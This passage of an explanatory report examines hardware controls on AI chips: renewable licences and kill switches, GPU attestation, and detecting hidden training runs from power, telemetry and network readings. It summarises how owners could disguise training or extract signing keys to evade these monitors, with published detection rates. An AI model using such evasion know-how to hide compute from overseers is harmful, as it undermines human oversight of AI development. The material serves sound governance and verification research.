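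A renewable licence reverses the default, so the chip stops unless a new permission arrives. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. The control pilot follows the same principle, since a charger cuts the power when the car's signal disappears. The two designs for chips fail in different ways:

| Event | Switch that waits for a stop command | Licence that must be renewed |
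|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key forges a message | The chip rejects the false command | The chip rejects the false licence |
| Someone blocks genuine messages | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Someone resends an old message | The chip could stop again, unless it can tell that the command is old | The chip could run longer, unless it can tell that the licence is used |
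| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop every chip that obeys the key | The thief can keep every chip running |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop a chip | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |
| The key holder abuses the key | The holder sends a wrongful command | The holder refuses to renew |

A location check depends on a secret inside the chip that the owner must not be able to read. For a licence check, the chip needs only the issuer's public key, so an owner who read everything stored in the chip still could not forge a licence. The issuer's signing key is therefore the secret that needs the most protection.

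News reports also use "kill switch" for systems that act on a program, whereas the switches proposed for export control would disable the chip. For example, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Sentry, a security platform that can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary.

### Offline licensing through firmware

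In January 2024, CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, sketched a security module that would block a chip without current firmware and, where required, an up-to-date operating licence. Later that year, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It works as follows:

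1. **Request.** The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator. For a chip with no network connection, an email or a web form is enough.
2. **Signed licence.** The regulator returns a small signed file with the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. **Check.** The chip verifies the signature, confirms that the file carries its own identity number, and rejects any licence number that is not higher than the last one it used.
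4. **Counter.** The chip permanently records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it runs.
5. **Expiry.** At zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and displays an error message asking for one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use them up in

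10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days.

The design depends on two hardware features. First, the chip must check at start-up that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and must block a return to older versions that lack the licensing code. Second, it must have memory that the owner cannot rewrite, which holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licences. Petrie considers three other features helpful but less important: signed reports of which licences the chip has used, several meters that can be compared with one another, and packaging that reveals tampering. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has the two essential features.

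The amount of free protected memory has not been made public. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, five years of monthly licences need about 60 bits and five years of daily licences about 1,800, so an existing chip might have room for monthly licences but not daily ones. A chip without enough memory could instead use challenge and response, in which it generates a random number at every start, requires the regulator to sign it and checks the signature.

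Petrie admits several other weaknesses. An owner might save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stops issuing them, so the regulator should demand proof that the chip has used its old licences. If the manufacturer signs a flawed firmware version, a chip last updated before that version can run it indefinitely. Owners might also try to disable the halt or to make the meter undercount, and the defence against disabling the halt depends on how the manufacturer builds it. Without new hardware, the system is also open to physical attacks, though Petrie expects these to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

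Chips already sold present a more basic problem, because the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring installation for warranty coverage or for easier access to future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade a smuggler, so a licensing update released now would do little about the smuggled computers that Jensen Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing, unless their new owners needed later firmware for some other reason.

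### Thousands of switches in one chip

The 2025 design builds the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block generates its own random number and needs a signed licence for that number. The block's allowance of operations starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the work and the chip's results become useless.

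The blocks are small. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Some blocks could use different cryptographic methods, so that a flaw in one method would not unlock the whole chip.

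A fleet of a million chips would need two billion licences a day in one of Petrie's calculations, which assumes a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. Computers can sign that many, but the issuer would have to run a large service without interruption. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. Petrie concedes that this could worry operators of isolated data centres, who would want to be sure that none of their own data was hidden in the numbers.

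*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates off switches of this kind as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If the work began in December 2026, deployment would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

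A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence runs out. Ansari's review describes a version of offline licensing from RAND in which an expired chip drops to 1 percent of its performance. It compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which, according to O'Gara and colleagues, customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. At 1 percent, 10,000 smuggled chips would do at most the work of 100 licensed ones. A lawful user whose licence lapsed by accident might still be able to save unfinished work and request a new licence, which would make recovery easier, but the slowdown would be nearly as disruptive as a full shutdown because a one-day job would take 100 days.

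### A 30-day licence

Suppose that each licence allows 30 days of continuous running, and that on day 10 the regulator learns that someone has smuggled a chip. The regulator refuses any further licences, but the chip keeps running for

30 − 10 = 20 days.

The firmware design counts clock cycles rather than calendar days, so if the owner ran the chip half the time, those 20 days of work would last 40 days. With one spare licence in storage, the chip could run continuously for another 50 days. A power cut could end its use sooner, because the 2024 design discards any unused allowance when the chip loses power, and without a spare licence the chip would not compute again.

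Now suppose that the issuer's service fails for 31 days. Every licence without a spare runs out during the outage, including those of users who have done nothing wrong. A chip with r days left at the start is idle for

31 − r days.

A user who renewed just before the failure loses one day, and a user who was about to renew loses all 31. If renewal dates are spread evenly, users lose an average of 16 days, or just over half of all computing time during the outage. A data centre that loses power during the outage also loses its remaining allowances.

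Giving every user a spare licence would reduce the loss to a day at most, provided that nobody had to restart, but it would also let the smuggler run for 50 days instead of 20. With daily licences, a smuggled chip would stop within a day, but if the issuer failed for two days, every lawful chip would stop within a day too. The regulator cannot remove this trade-off, because until it discovers the smuggling it has no reason to treat the smuggler differently from a lawful owner. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

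### Who could stop chips wrongly?

The forged charging signals stopped service more reliably than they did anything else, and any stranger could send them because the real ones were unsigned. Signed licences prevent a stranger from stopping a chip with a forged message, but there are still several other ways to stop one.

The issuer can misuse the switch most easily, because it only has to refuse to renew a licence. It might do so because of a mistaken customer record, a trade dispute or a change of government, and the cryptography works the same way whether or not the refusal is justified. Some proposals would deliberately use the switch against owners who had not smuggled anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting AI training above an agreed amount of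 computation worldwide. A country that relied on imported chips would have to trust whoever controlled that button. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable.

An outsider could attack the issuer instead of the chips. If the issuer's servers went offline for longer than the licences lasted, lawful chips would stop. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, chips that accepted only that key would stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and special hardware to protect the keys. Backups make permanent loss less likely, but they also give thieves more copies to steal, and in this design a stolen key would let smugglers issue their own licences.

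A chip could also stop because of its own faults. In the 2024 design, a disagreement between the meters has to trigger a penalty, such as discarding the rest of the allowance, to deter tampering. A worn or faulty meter could trigger the same penalty, much as an odd pilot signal put the Tesla in the ChargeX tests into an error state.

Having thousands of blocks may increase this risk. One faulty block can spoil a whole computation, because every block controls something essential. Suppose that each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing to work. With 10,000 blocks, the share of chips with at least one such fault would be

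1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

That failure rate is only an illustration. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop lawful use, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control the risk. Testing before sale should find many permanent defects, but it is less suited to finding a design error that appears only after months of renewals.

Linking the switch to a location check could also shut down honest owners' chips by mistake. Ansari describes a proposal by Brass and Aarne for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. An honest owner with a slow internet route can fail a ping-based check, and region locking would then disable the chip before an inspector could see it.

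### Nvidia's case and the Chinese inquiry

China raised the possibility of misuse at the end of July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that it was investigating whether Nvidia's H20 chips contained features that could track them or shut them down. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that the Trump administration had recently said it would approve exports of the H20 to China, which it had previously restricted. That article describes an investigation prompted by concerns and reports no technical evidence of a hidden switch. It therefore supports a weaker claim than the headline of a 2025 post on the security blog Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

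The regulator also summoned Nvidia. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former American government cybersecurity official, responded with a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, he denied that Nvidia's GPUs contained kill switches and argued that no government should require them. The American bill under discussion did not require kill switches, and this is explicit in later versions.

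Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its post lists places where its GPUs work, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot disable a whole system. Companies and governments hurried to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors when researchers found them, and Nvidia objects to adding a new weakness on purpose. Like the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it cites the Clipper chip, and it says the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

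The argument about a single point of failure is sound. Petrie's thousands of blocks all depend on the same authority for their licences, so the redundancy that guards against a dishonest owner doesn't protect an honest one if that authority fails. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A renewable licence would give the dealer even more power, because the brake would come on every month unless the dealer released it.

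Other parts of Nvidia's case are weaker. Its list of uses includes casino machines and game consoles, but most proposals concern only data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The Clipper comparison is also weak, because a licence check does not need to read anyone's messages. Nvidia also writes that there is no "good" secret backdoor, but a licensing system established by law and described in published papers would not be secret.

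Petrie points out that Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on its products in 2021, and thinks licensing would probably be simpler because the chip would not have to recognise different kinds of work. The mining limit did not let an outsider disable a chip, so it is a precedent for restricting use but not for a remote off switch.

The company repeated its denial in December 2025, when it introduced its monitoring software. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes it as saying no feature allows "NVIDIA or a remote actor to disable the NVIDIA GPU". This is compatible with Petrie's claim that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips. A foreign buyer therefore has to consider future updates as well as what the chip contains on delivery, although an owner who controls the servers can refuse an update.

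### Several key holders, limited powers and public designs

Supporters of off switches have three main replies to the fear of misuse. One is to divide the power to sign licences. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that each licence should need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. Ansari reports a related proposal that would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

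The difference between "all" and "a majority" matters a great deal. If a licence needs every signature, each government can stop the chips by withholding its own, so adding signatories increases the number of parties who could misuse the system. A majority rule prevents any one of them from doing so. It also copes better with outages. Suppose that three issuers each fail 1 percent of the time, independently of one another:

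| Signatures required for a licence | Share of time when nobody can get a licence |
|---|---|
| One issuer's, with no others involved | 1% |
| All three | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% |
| Any two of three | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% |

The reasoning is reversed for a stop command, because a wrongful shutdown is hardest when every party must sign. A majority rule still gives little protection if the governments are allies and refuse together. Ansari says nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing the power to disable chips. For the related idea of shared approval of training runs, the review finds no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen when one party fails to respond.

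Another reply is to limit what the mechanism can do. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund says a chip with ping-based location software would keep working normally even after someone moved it. Nvidia describes its monitoring software as read-only and unable to change how a GPU operates. This argument works well for location checks but not for an off switch, whose purpose is to stop or slow the chip.

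The Action Fund supports its case by quoting Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund leaves out the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in Nvidia's post. The omission matters because a check required by law is not optional. Nvidia's own monitoring software is also no longer optional for foreign companies that rent out its chips.

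The last response is to publish the design. Ansari cites a recommendation to build the controlling processor from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders can inspect the rules it enforces. For the firmware version, Petrie proposes independent auditors and rewards for reporting flaws. Publishing how the check works would not weaken the licences, because their security depends on the signing key.

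Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the finished chips match it. Petrie therefore suggests taking apart a random sample of manufactured chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design. A suspicious buyer such as China could do this with chips it had bought, if the manufacturer disclosed enough of the surrounding layout for the comparison.

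## Can reports of how a chip is used be trusted?

An AI chip can sign a report that nobody can forge without its device key. But the reports Nvidia's current chips sign describe the chip and its software, not the work it does. Finding out how much training a chip has done requires a measurement, and a signature does not show that the measurement is correct. Researchers have also tried to infer a chip's work from outside, mainly from its electricity use.

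### How attestation works

Nvidia publishes few details about the inside of its chips. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process for the H100 from patents, talks and experiments with the only open-source part of the system. It works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device key into fuses in the chip. It also issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip.
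2. When the chip starts, code that nobody can change loads the firmware and checks its signature. The chip measures its software and settings by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if the software changes. It derives a second key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a report.
4. The chip returns 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware, and signs them with the attestation key.
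5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the device key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a dishonest owner's driver could supply a false one, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the others.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that software and compares them with the measurements. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

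The last step matters because an old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

The same process now covers some of the equipment around the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, each attesting part in the switches that connect the GPUs of GB200 systems has a private key that only that part can use.

Every step depends on Nvidia, which installs the key, issues the certificates and supplies the reference values. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, its own service and Nvidia's, but only Nvidia's checks the GPU. Relying on Nvidia is acceptable for American export control but would be harder to accept in a treaty between the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that each side might distrust the other's chip designers and manufacturers.

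### What Nvidia's chips can attest

The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that the company's checking software can give for each GPU. They include the hardware model, an identity number, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on, and whether the random number and measurements match. Most of the others concern the certificates and reference files.

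No entry gives the number of operations a chip has performed, the model it is training, the user or the purpose. An optional entry identifies the links between a GPU and Nvidia's switches. This could help show which chips share a connection, but not whether they are working on the same task. A data centre could therefore pass every check regardless of whether its chips had spent the month training a very large model or doing nothing.

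This gap matters for laws that depend on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that such rules rely on developers' own figures, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check those figures.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects some data about use, including each chip's utilisation. The GPU separately signs integrity measurements, which Nvidia's service checks daily or on demand, returning a pass or fail. Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity measurements, so a pass shows that the GPU is in a known state but not that the utilisation figures are accurate.

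Nvidia also confirms that the service does not offer attestation for Hopper chips such as the H100, although in its list of claims it lists Hopper as an architecture that its checks accept.

Researchers have proposed more detailed reports. O'Gara and colleagues describe verifiable reports of the computation, data and training techniques used to make a model. Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates", in which the chips sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The certificates would also have to cover all the work done on the chips, because an owner could otherwise present genuine certificates for permitted work and leave out the rest. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might prevent this by allowing the chips to run only software that records everything.

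A chip could count its own operations to report the size of a run. Ansari says the H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, which a manufacturer could adapt. But engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so he considers using them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest owner. He says secure metering on the chip still needs research and development.

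### Genuine reports and correct measurements

A verifier has to ask whether a report is genuine and also whether the quantity in it is correct. A signature answers only the first question, as these examples show:

| What happens | Is the signature valid? | Is the quantity correct? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider invents a reading and has no key | No | No |
| The owner's software invents a reading and gets the chip to sign it | Yes | No |
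| A protected part of the chip reads its own counter and signs the result | Yes | Yes, if the counter is accurate |
| A sealed meter signs the power reading for one cable, but the building has two | Yes | Correct for the cable, wrong for the building |

#### Physical access and the signing key

Even the answer to the first question depends on the signing key staying secret. In 2025, academic researchers obtained signing keys from server processors by physically accessing their memory connections. This also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs that relied on those processors.

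Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remained out of scope. AMD, the other main maker of server processors, took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. Neither appears to have announced a change of position in 2026.

According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's design accounts for attackers with physical access who intercept data between the processor and the GPU, but it excludes attacks that open the GPU's package because the company considers them highly impractical.

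These limits make more sense for the product's original purpose, protecting a cloud customer's data from other users and the cloud company's staff. In export control, the suspect may own the chip and have years alone with it. The 2025 work shows that a verifier cannot assume every valid signature from a server is genuine when the owner is the suspect. That work involved the processors' keys, so it does not show that anyone has copied a GPU's device key, on which ping-based location checks depend.

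#### Readings from software the owner controls

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings that every recent Nvidia GPU already provides, including power, temperature and memory use. Their method does not look at the model or its data, and collecting the readings does not slow the chip. But an owner who controls the software could send the verifier false readings.

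They therefore name three conditions for using the method against a chip's owner:

- the monitoring program must read the counters by a route that the owner can't alter;
- the chip must sign the readings together with a fresh random number, so that nobody can substitute readings from permitted work;
- the chip must attest that the monitoring program itself is the approved one.

Ordinary attestation can help with the last condition. The first is the hardest to meet because it requires protecting the measurement as well as the report. If all three were met, the verifier would have genuine readings of the chip's power and memory use, but would still have to infer from them what the chip was doing.

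### Readings from outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamp a probe around a GPU's power cables, which requires none of the owner's software. The verifier can own the probe, and the method doesn't rely on the chip to report anything.

Power use can reveal training because training follows a regular cycle. The chips process a batch of data, calculate corrections to the model and then exchange the results before starting the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together, and their power use falls by about 30 percent during each exchange, roughly once a second. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no such pattern because requests arrive at random. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likewise describes inference power as varying randomly, while training keeps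 thousands of chips near full power for days or months.

A power meter is the proposal for AI chips most similar to the control pilot, because any equipment that draws power in the right pattern gives the expected reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) acknowledge in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that their method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. A scientific program with a similar cycle, or requests that arrive at regular intervals, could also trigger it.

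Hiding a training run is harder than imitating a car, though. Someone can forge the charging signal just by reproducing a resistance, but an owner who wants to hide training has to change the computation itself, which usually makes it slower or less efficient.

#### Published accuracy

The main published results for recognising training are as follows:

| Source | Where the readings come from | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
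|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Ansari | Power, network and processor use in a cooperative cloud | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the GPU, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cables of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

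The percentages are not directly comparable, because both missed training and false alarms lower accuracy, while a detection rate measures only the share of training that the method finds.

Rahman and Tajdari's result comes from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 runs in which they disguised the training. Their detector always recognised disguises it had been trained on, but did less well on new ones. The 43 to 87 percent range comes from tests in which the person hiding the training could study an earlier version of the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2 percent as the detector's average against disguises it had not seen, but Rahman and Tajdari's figure for that test is 92.2 percent, or 95.2 percent excluding cases where the evader had inside knowledge.

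Rahman and Tajdari's detector also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of non-training work as training. A cloud company that ran 1,000 lawful jobs with the same mix of work would have to explain about 31 of them.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. Their detector caught at least 99 percent of three disguises, even without earlier examples of that disguise. The extra rule improved the result for the fourth, but they designed it with that disguise in mind, so it may help less against a new one. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp made all the recordings on a single H200 and have not shown that the detector works on other chips.

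A meter at the entrance to a data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues found that it would need to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. They analysed the readings in five-minute windows, of which there are 288 in a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each window, a data centre that did no large training would still trigger

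288 × 0.01 ≈ 3 alarms a day.

They therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. This reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days in which no large training run took place. Ansari had written in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. This result provides one, though only from simulated data.

Only one type of disguise, of the eight that Kimpson and colleagues tested, hid most of the windows. Its strongest form hid 73 percent of them, but the remaining windows still exposed 87 percent of runs within a day. Of the 200 simulated runs with this disguise, 25 would probably have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In an experiment on a model with 30 million parameters, the disguise required 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. That would be a heavy burden for a company racing its competitors,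 but a government determined to break a treaty might accept it. Leading AI models are far larger, so the extra computation needed at full scale is unknown.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying a chip's work from its power use alone would probably be difficult if a state were trying to hide that work. Newer results are more encouraging, but none comes from a full-sized data centre, and no government team has tried to defeat the detectors.

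#### Heat and network traffic

Heat is a coarser signal. Ansari reports that infrared images could reveal an undeclared data centre, but the computers in a warm building could be doing almost anything. Temperature is more useful when combined with other readings, as in Rahman and Tajdari's detector.

Network traffic can reveal more, because chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, and they attribute this partly to traffic between the chips. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier would compare the sample with what the owner's declared work should produce. This is a stronger check than a power reading alone because the content of the data has to match as well as the amount.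 But the analysis is an open research problem, and the strongest version would require new hardware beside the chips.

### Sealed sensors, several readings and inspections

Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors in enclosures that reveal tampering, having inspectors open a random sample of them, and using cameras to catch anyone bypassing a meter. These measures protect the connection between the sensor and what it measures. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that their probe would need protection against tampering, and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

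The owner also needs protection, because a sensor could be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even users' text. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public sensor design, take apart a sample of the devices and limit how much data each device can send. Sensors that take fewer readings might also reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when its readings were cut from 10 million per second to about 39,000, but they did not test whether this would protect a model's secrets.

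To find undeclared work, Baker and colleagues would compare the hours for which chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose that an owner declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At 50 percent utilisation, the run should take

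10²⁵ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours.

If power meters show that all 10,000 chips were active for 30 days, they ran for 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours, and 23 percent of those are unexplained. At 40 percent utilisation, however, the run would take 6.9 million chip-hours and leave less than 4 percent unexplained. The same readings could therefore mean that the operator hid a large project, or that it reported its work truthfully but used the chips inefficiently.

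Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation, so that an owner could not hide work by claiming to be inefficient. They would offer honest owners help in reaching that level. The verifier would also rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that it happened. Baker and colleagues concede that an owner might fake the expected physical pattern, and they call for research on more measurements to prevent this.

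No single reading has to be decisive in their plan, which has six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If two independent checks each missed 13 percent of violations, both would miss only

0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 1.7 percent.

The calculation fails if one disguise can defeat both checks, which is a real possibility for power readings. The same general type of disguise caused the most problems for both Rahman and Tajdari's internal counters and Gargiulo and Kulp's outside probe, so a second power sensor would add less protection than a network tap or an employee willing to report a violation.

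Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not ready. They also suggest limiting what chips can do instead of trying to recognise what they are doing. For example, inspectors could confirm that a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry enough data to answer users in text, but not enough for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The verifier would not need to interpret a power reading, but inspectors would have to check that nobody added a faster cable.

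## How does a chip differ from a charging connector?

An AI chip is much harder to imitate than a charging plug, because it can hold a secret and a plug cannot. But the person with a motive to defeat the chip often owns it, whereas the charging attacker had brief access to someone else's equipment. The main differences are as follows:

| Point | Charging connector | AI chip | Enforcement on chips is |
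|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A resistance or voltage that any device can reproduce | A device key that only one chip holds | Stronger |
| Access to signals | Pins that a person can touch | Mostly microscopic wires inside a package | Stronger |
| Software | The pilot circuit checks no software | The chip runs only firmware its maker has signed | Stronger |
| Control of the design | Many companies and several standards | One maker per chip | Stronger, unless someone steals the maker's signing key |
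| Site | Car parks, streets and homes | Often thousands of chips in one building | Stronger, if inspectors may enter |
| Attacker | A passer-by with minutes to spare | Possibly the owner, with years | Weaker |
| Attacker's resources | One person with cheap equipment | Possibly a state | Weaker |
| Outside connections | Two signal wires | Power, clock and network, all under the owner's control | Weaker |
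| Repair | New parts in plugs and cars | New firmware, but the same silicon | Stronger for firmware flaws only |

### Secrets, wires and signed firmware

Shi and colleagues took apart a Chinese AC plug and found a few simple parts and a mechanical switch, with nothing to detect tampering. Many commercial plugs have casings that resist opening, so the group built a tool that works out a plug's electrical properties from the outside. The casings don't prevent this, because the car has to read those properties at the plug's pins.

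A chip's pins do not expose its device key in the same way, even to someone who records every signature it sends. The narrowest wires inside a modern AI chip are a few tens of nanometres wide, less than a thousandth the width of a hair, and lie under the package and other layers of metal. Reaching them takes laboratory equipment and may destroy the chip.

Signed firmware protects the chip from altered software. NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, from its Volta generation. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and defences against attackers who disturb a chip to cause errors. Hopper, the H100's generation, added an on-chip root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend.

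Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the order of a GPU's startup checks. A security processor inside the GPU first completes its own secure boot. It then authenticates and starts the next piece of firmware, which loads the program that manages the rest of the GPU. A charger does not authenticate a device on the control pilot in this way.

Another difference is that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, with Nvidia leading in design and TSMC in manufacturing, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A regulator could therefore improve the security of most new AI chips by dealing with very few companies, while a change to a charging standard needs support from many carmakers and charger manufacturers. The drawback is that these chips all depend on the same maker. Petrie warns that a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, or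 an employee who planted a backdoor, could make altered firmware look genuine.

Having one maker also doesn't guarantee that every chip has the same protection. NVIDIA told customers in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* that a severe shortage of one security component had led it to sell six cards, including a version of the A100, both with and without that component. Only the part number distinguished the two versions. Cards without the component still had the GPU's own root of trust but lacked the further security features the component added. On the H100 NVL, a component of this type checks the firmware and blocks old versions, which are the functions an offline licence would need. A regulator who relies on such a feature therefore has to check part numbers as well as model names.

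### Owners and passers-by

Someone who spoofs charging signals has to work unseen and leave a device where a driver or an operator might find it. Both are victims of the attack, so both have a reason to report a fault. If a chip's owner attacks the chip, perhaps only an employee who objects would report it. The owner can also practise on spare chips, break a few, hire specialists, and keep trying for the chip's whole working life.

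Manufacturers usually design product security for an owner who is defending the equipment. In *Security*, part of the manual for its H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA tells customers to protect the hardware from unauthorised access and to put its management connection behind a firewall. This is good advice for a hospital, but in a smuggler's data centre the firewall would also block messages from the manufacturer or a regulator.

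The owner also supplies everything that enters the chip, including its power, its cooling and the clock signal that times its connection to the server. Abnormal conditions can make a chip err, so Nvidia added defences against deliberate faults. The H100's connection to its memory is better protected than its other connections, because the memory and the processor share a package. In 2025, researchers obtained signing keys from server processors that use memory on separate modules, which an owner can reach much more easily. Network traffic has to leave the package, so the owner can always block it.

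The protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. A shell company that resells a few hundred chips has to make a profit, so an expensive attack may not be worthwhile. O'Gara and colleagues say that defences may have to withstand attackers as capable as a state, which could pay for an attack that no smuggler would attempt. Scher and Thiergart, who consider treaties between governments, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The same chip could therefore be secure enough to enforce export rules against most smugglers but not to verify a treaty.

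Inspection makes up for some of this. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that the largest data centres then under construction would each hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. One visit could therefore cover several times as many chips as the 40,949 fast-charging points on the German list. But inspectors need the owner's permission or a government's help to enter, and they can visit only the data centres they know about.

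### Tamper evidence, resistance and response

A device can protect itself against someone who tries to open it in several ways, and most secure products combine them:

| Protection | How it works | Against an owner with years to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Opening the device leaves visible damage, such as a torn seal | Useful only if an inspector examines the device |
| Tamper resistance | A hard casing or coating makes the device difficult to open | Delays the attack and makes it more expensive |
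| Tamper response | Sensors detect the attempt, and the device erases its keys or destroys itself | Works without an inspector, but can also harm an honest owner |

Tamper evidence works best in a data centre that the owner has declared, because inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If the owner has opened a fraction f of the chips and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one opened chip is

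1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

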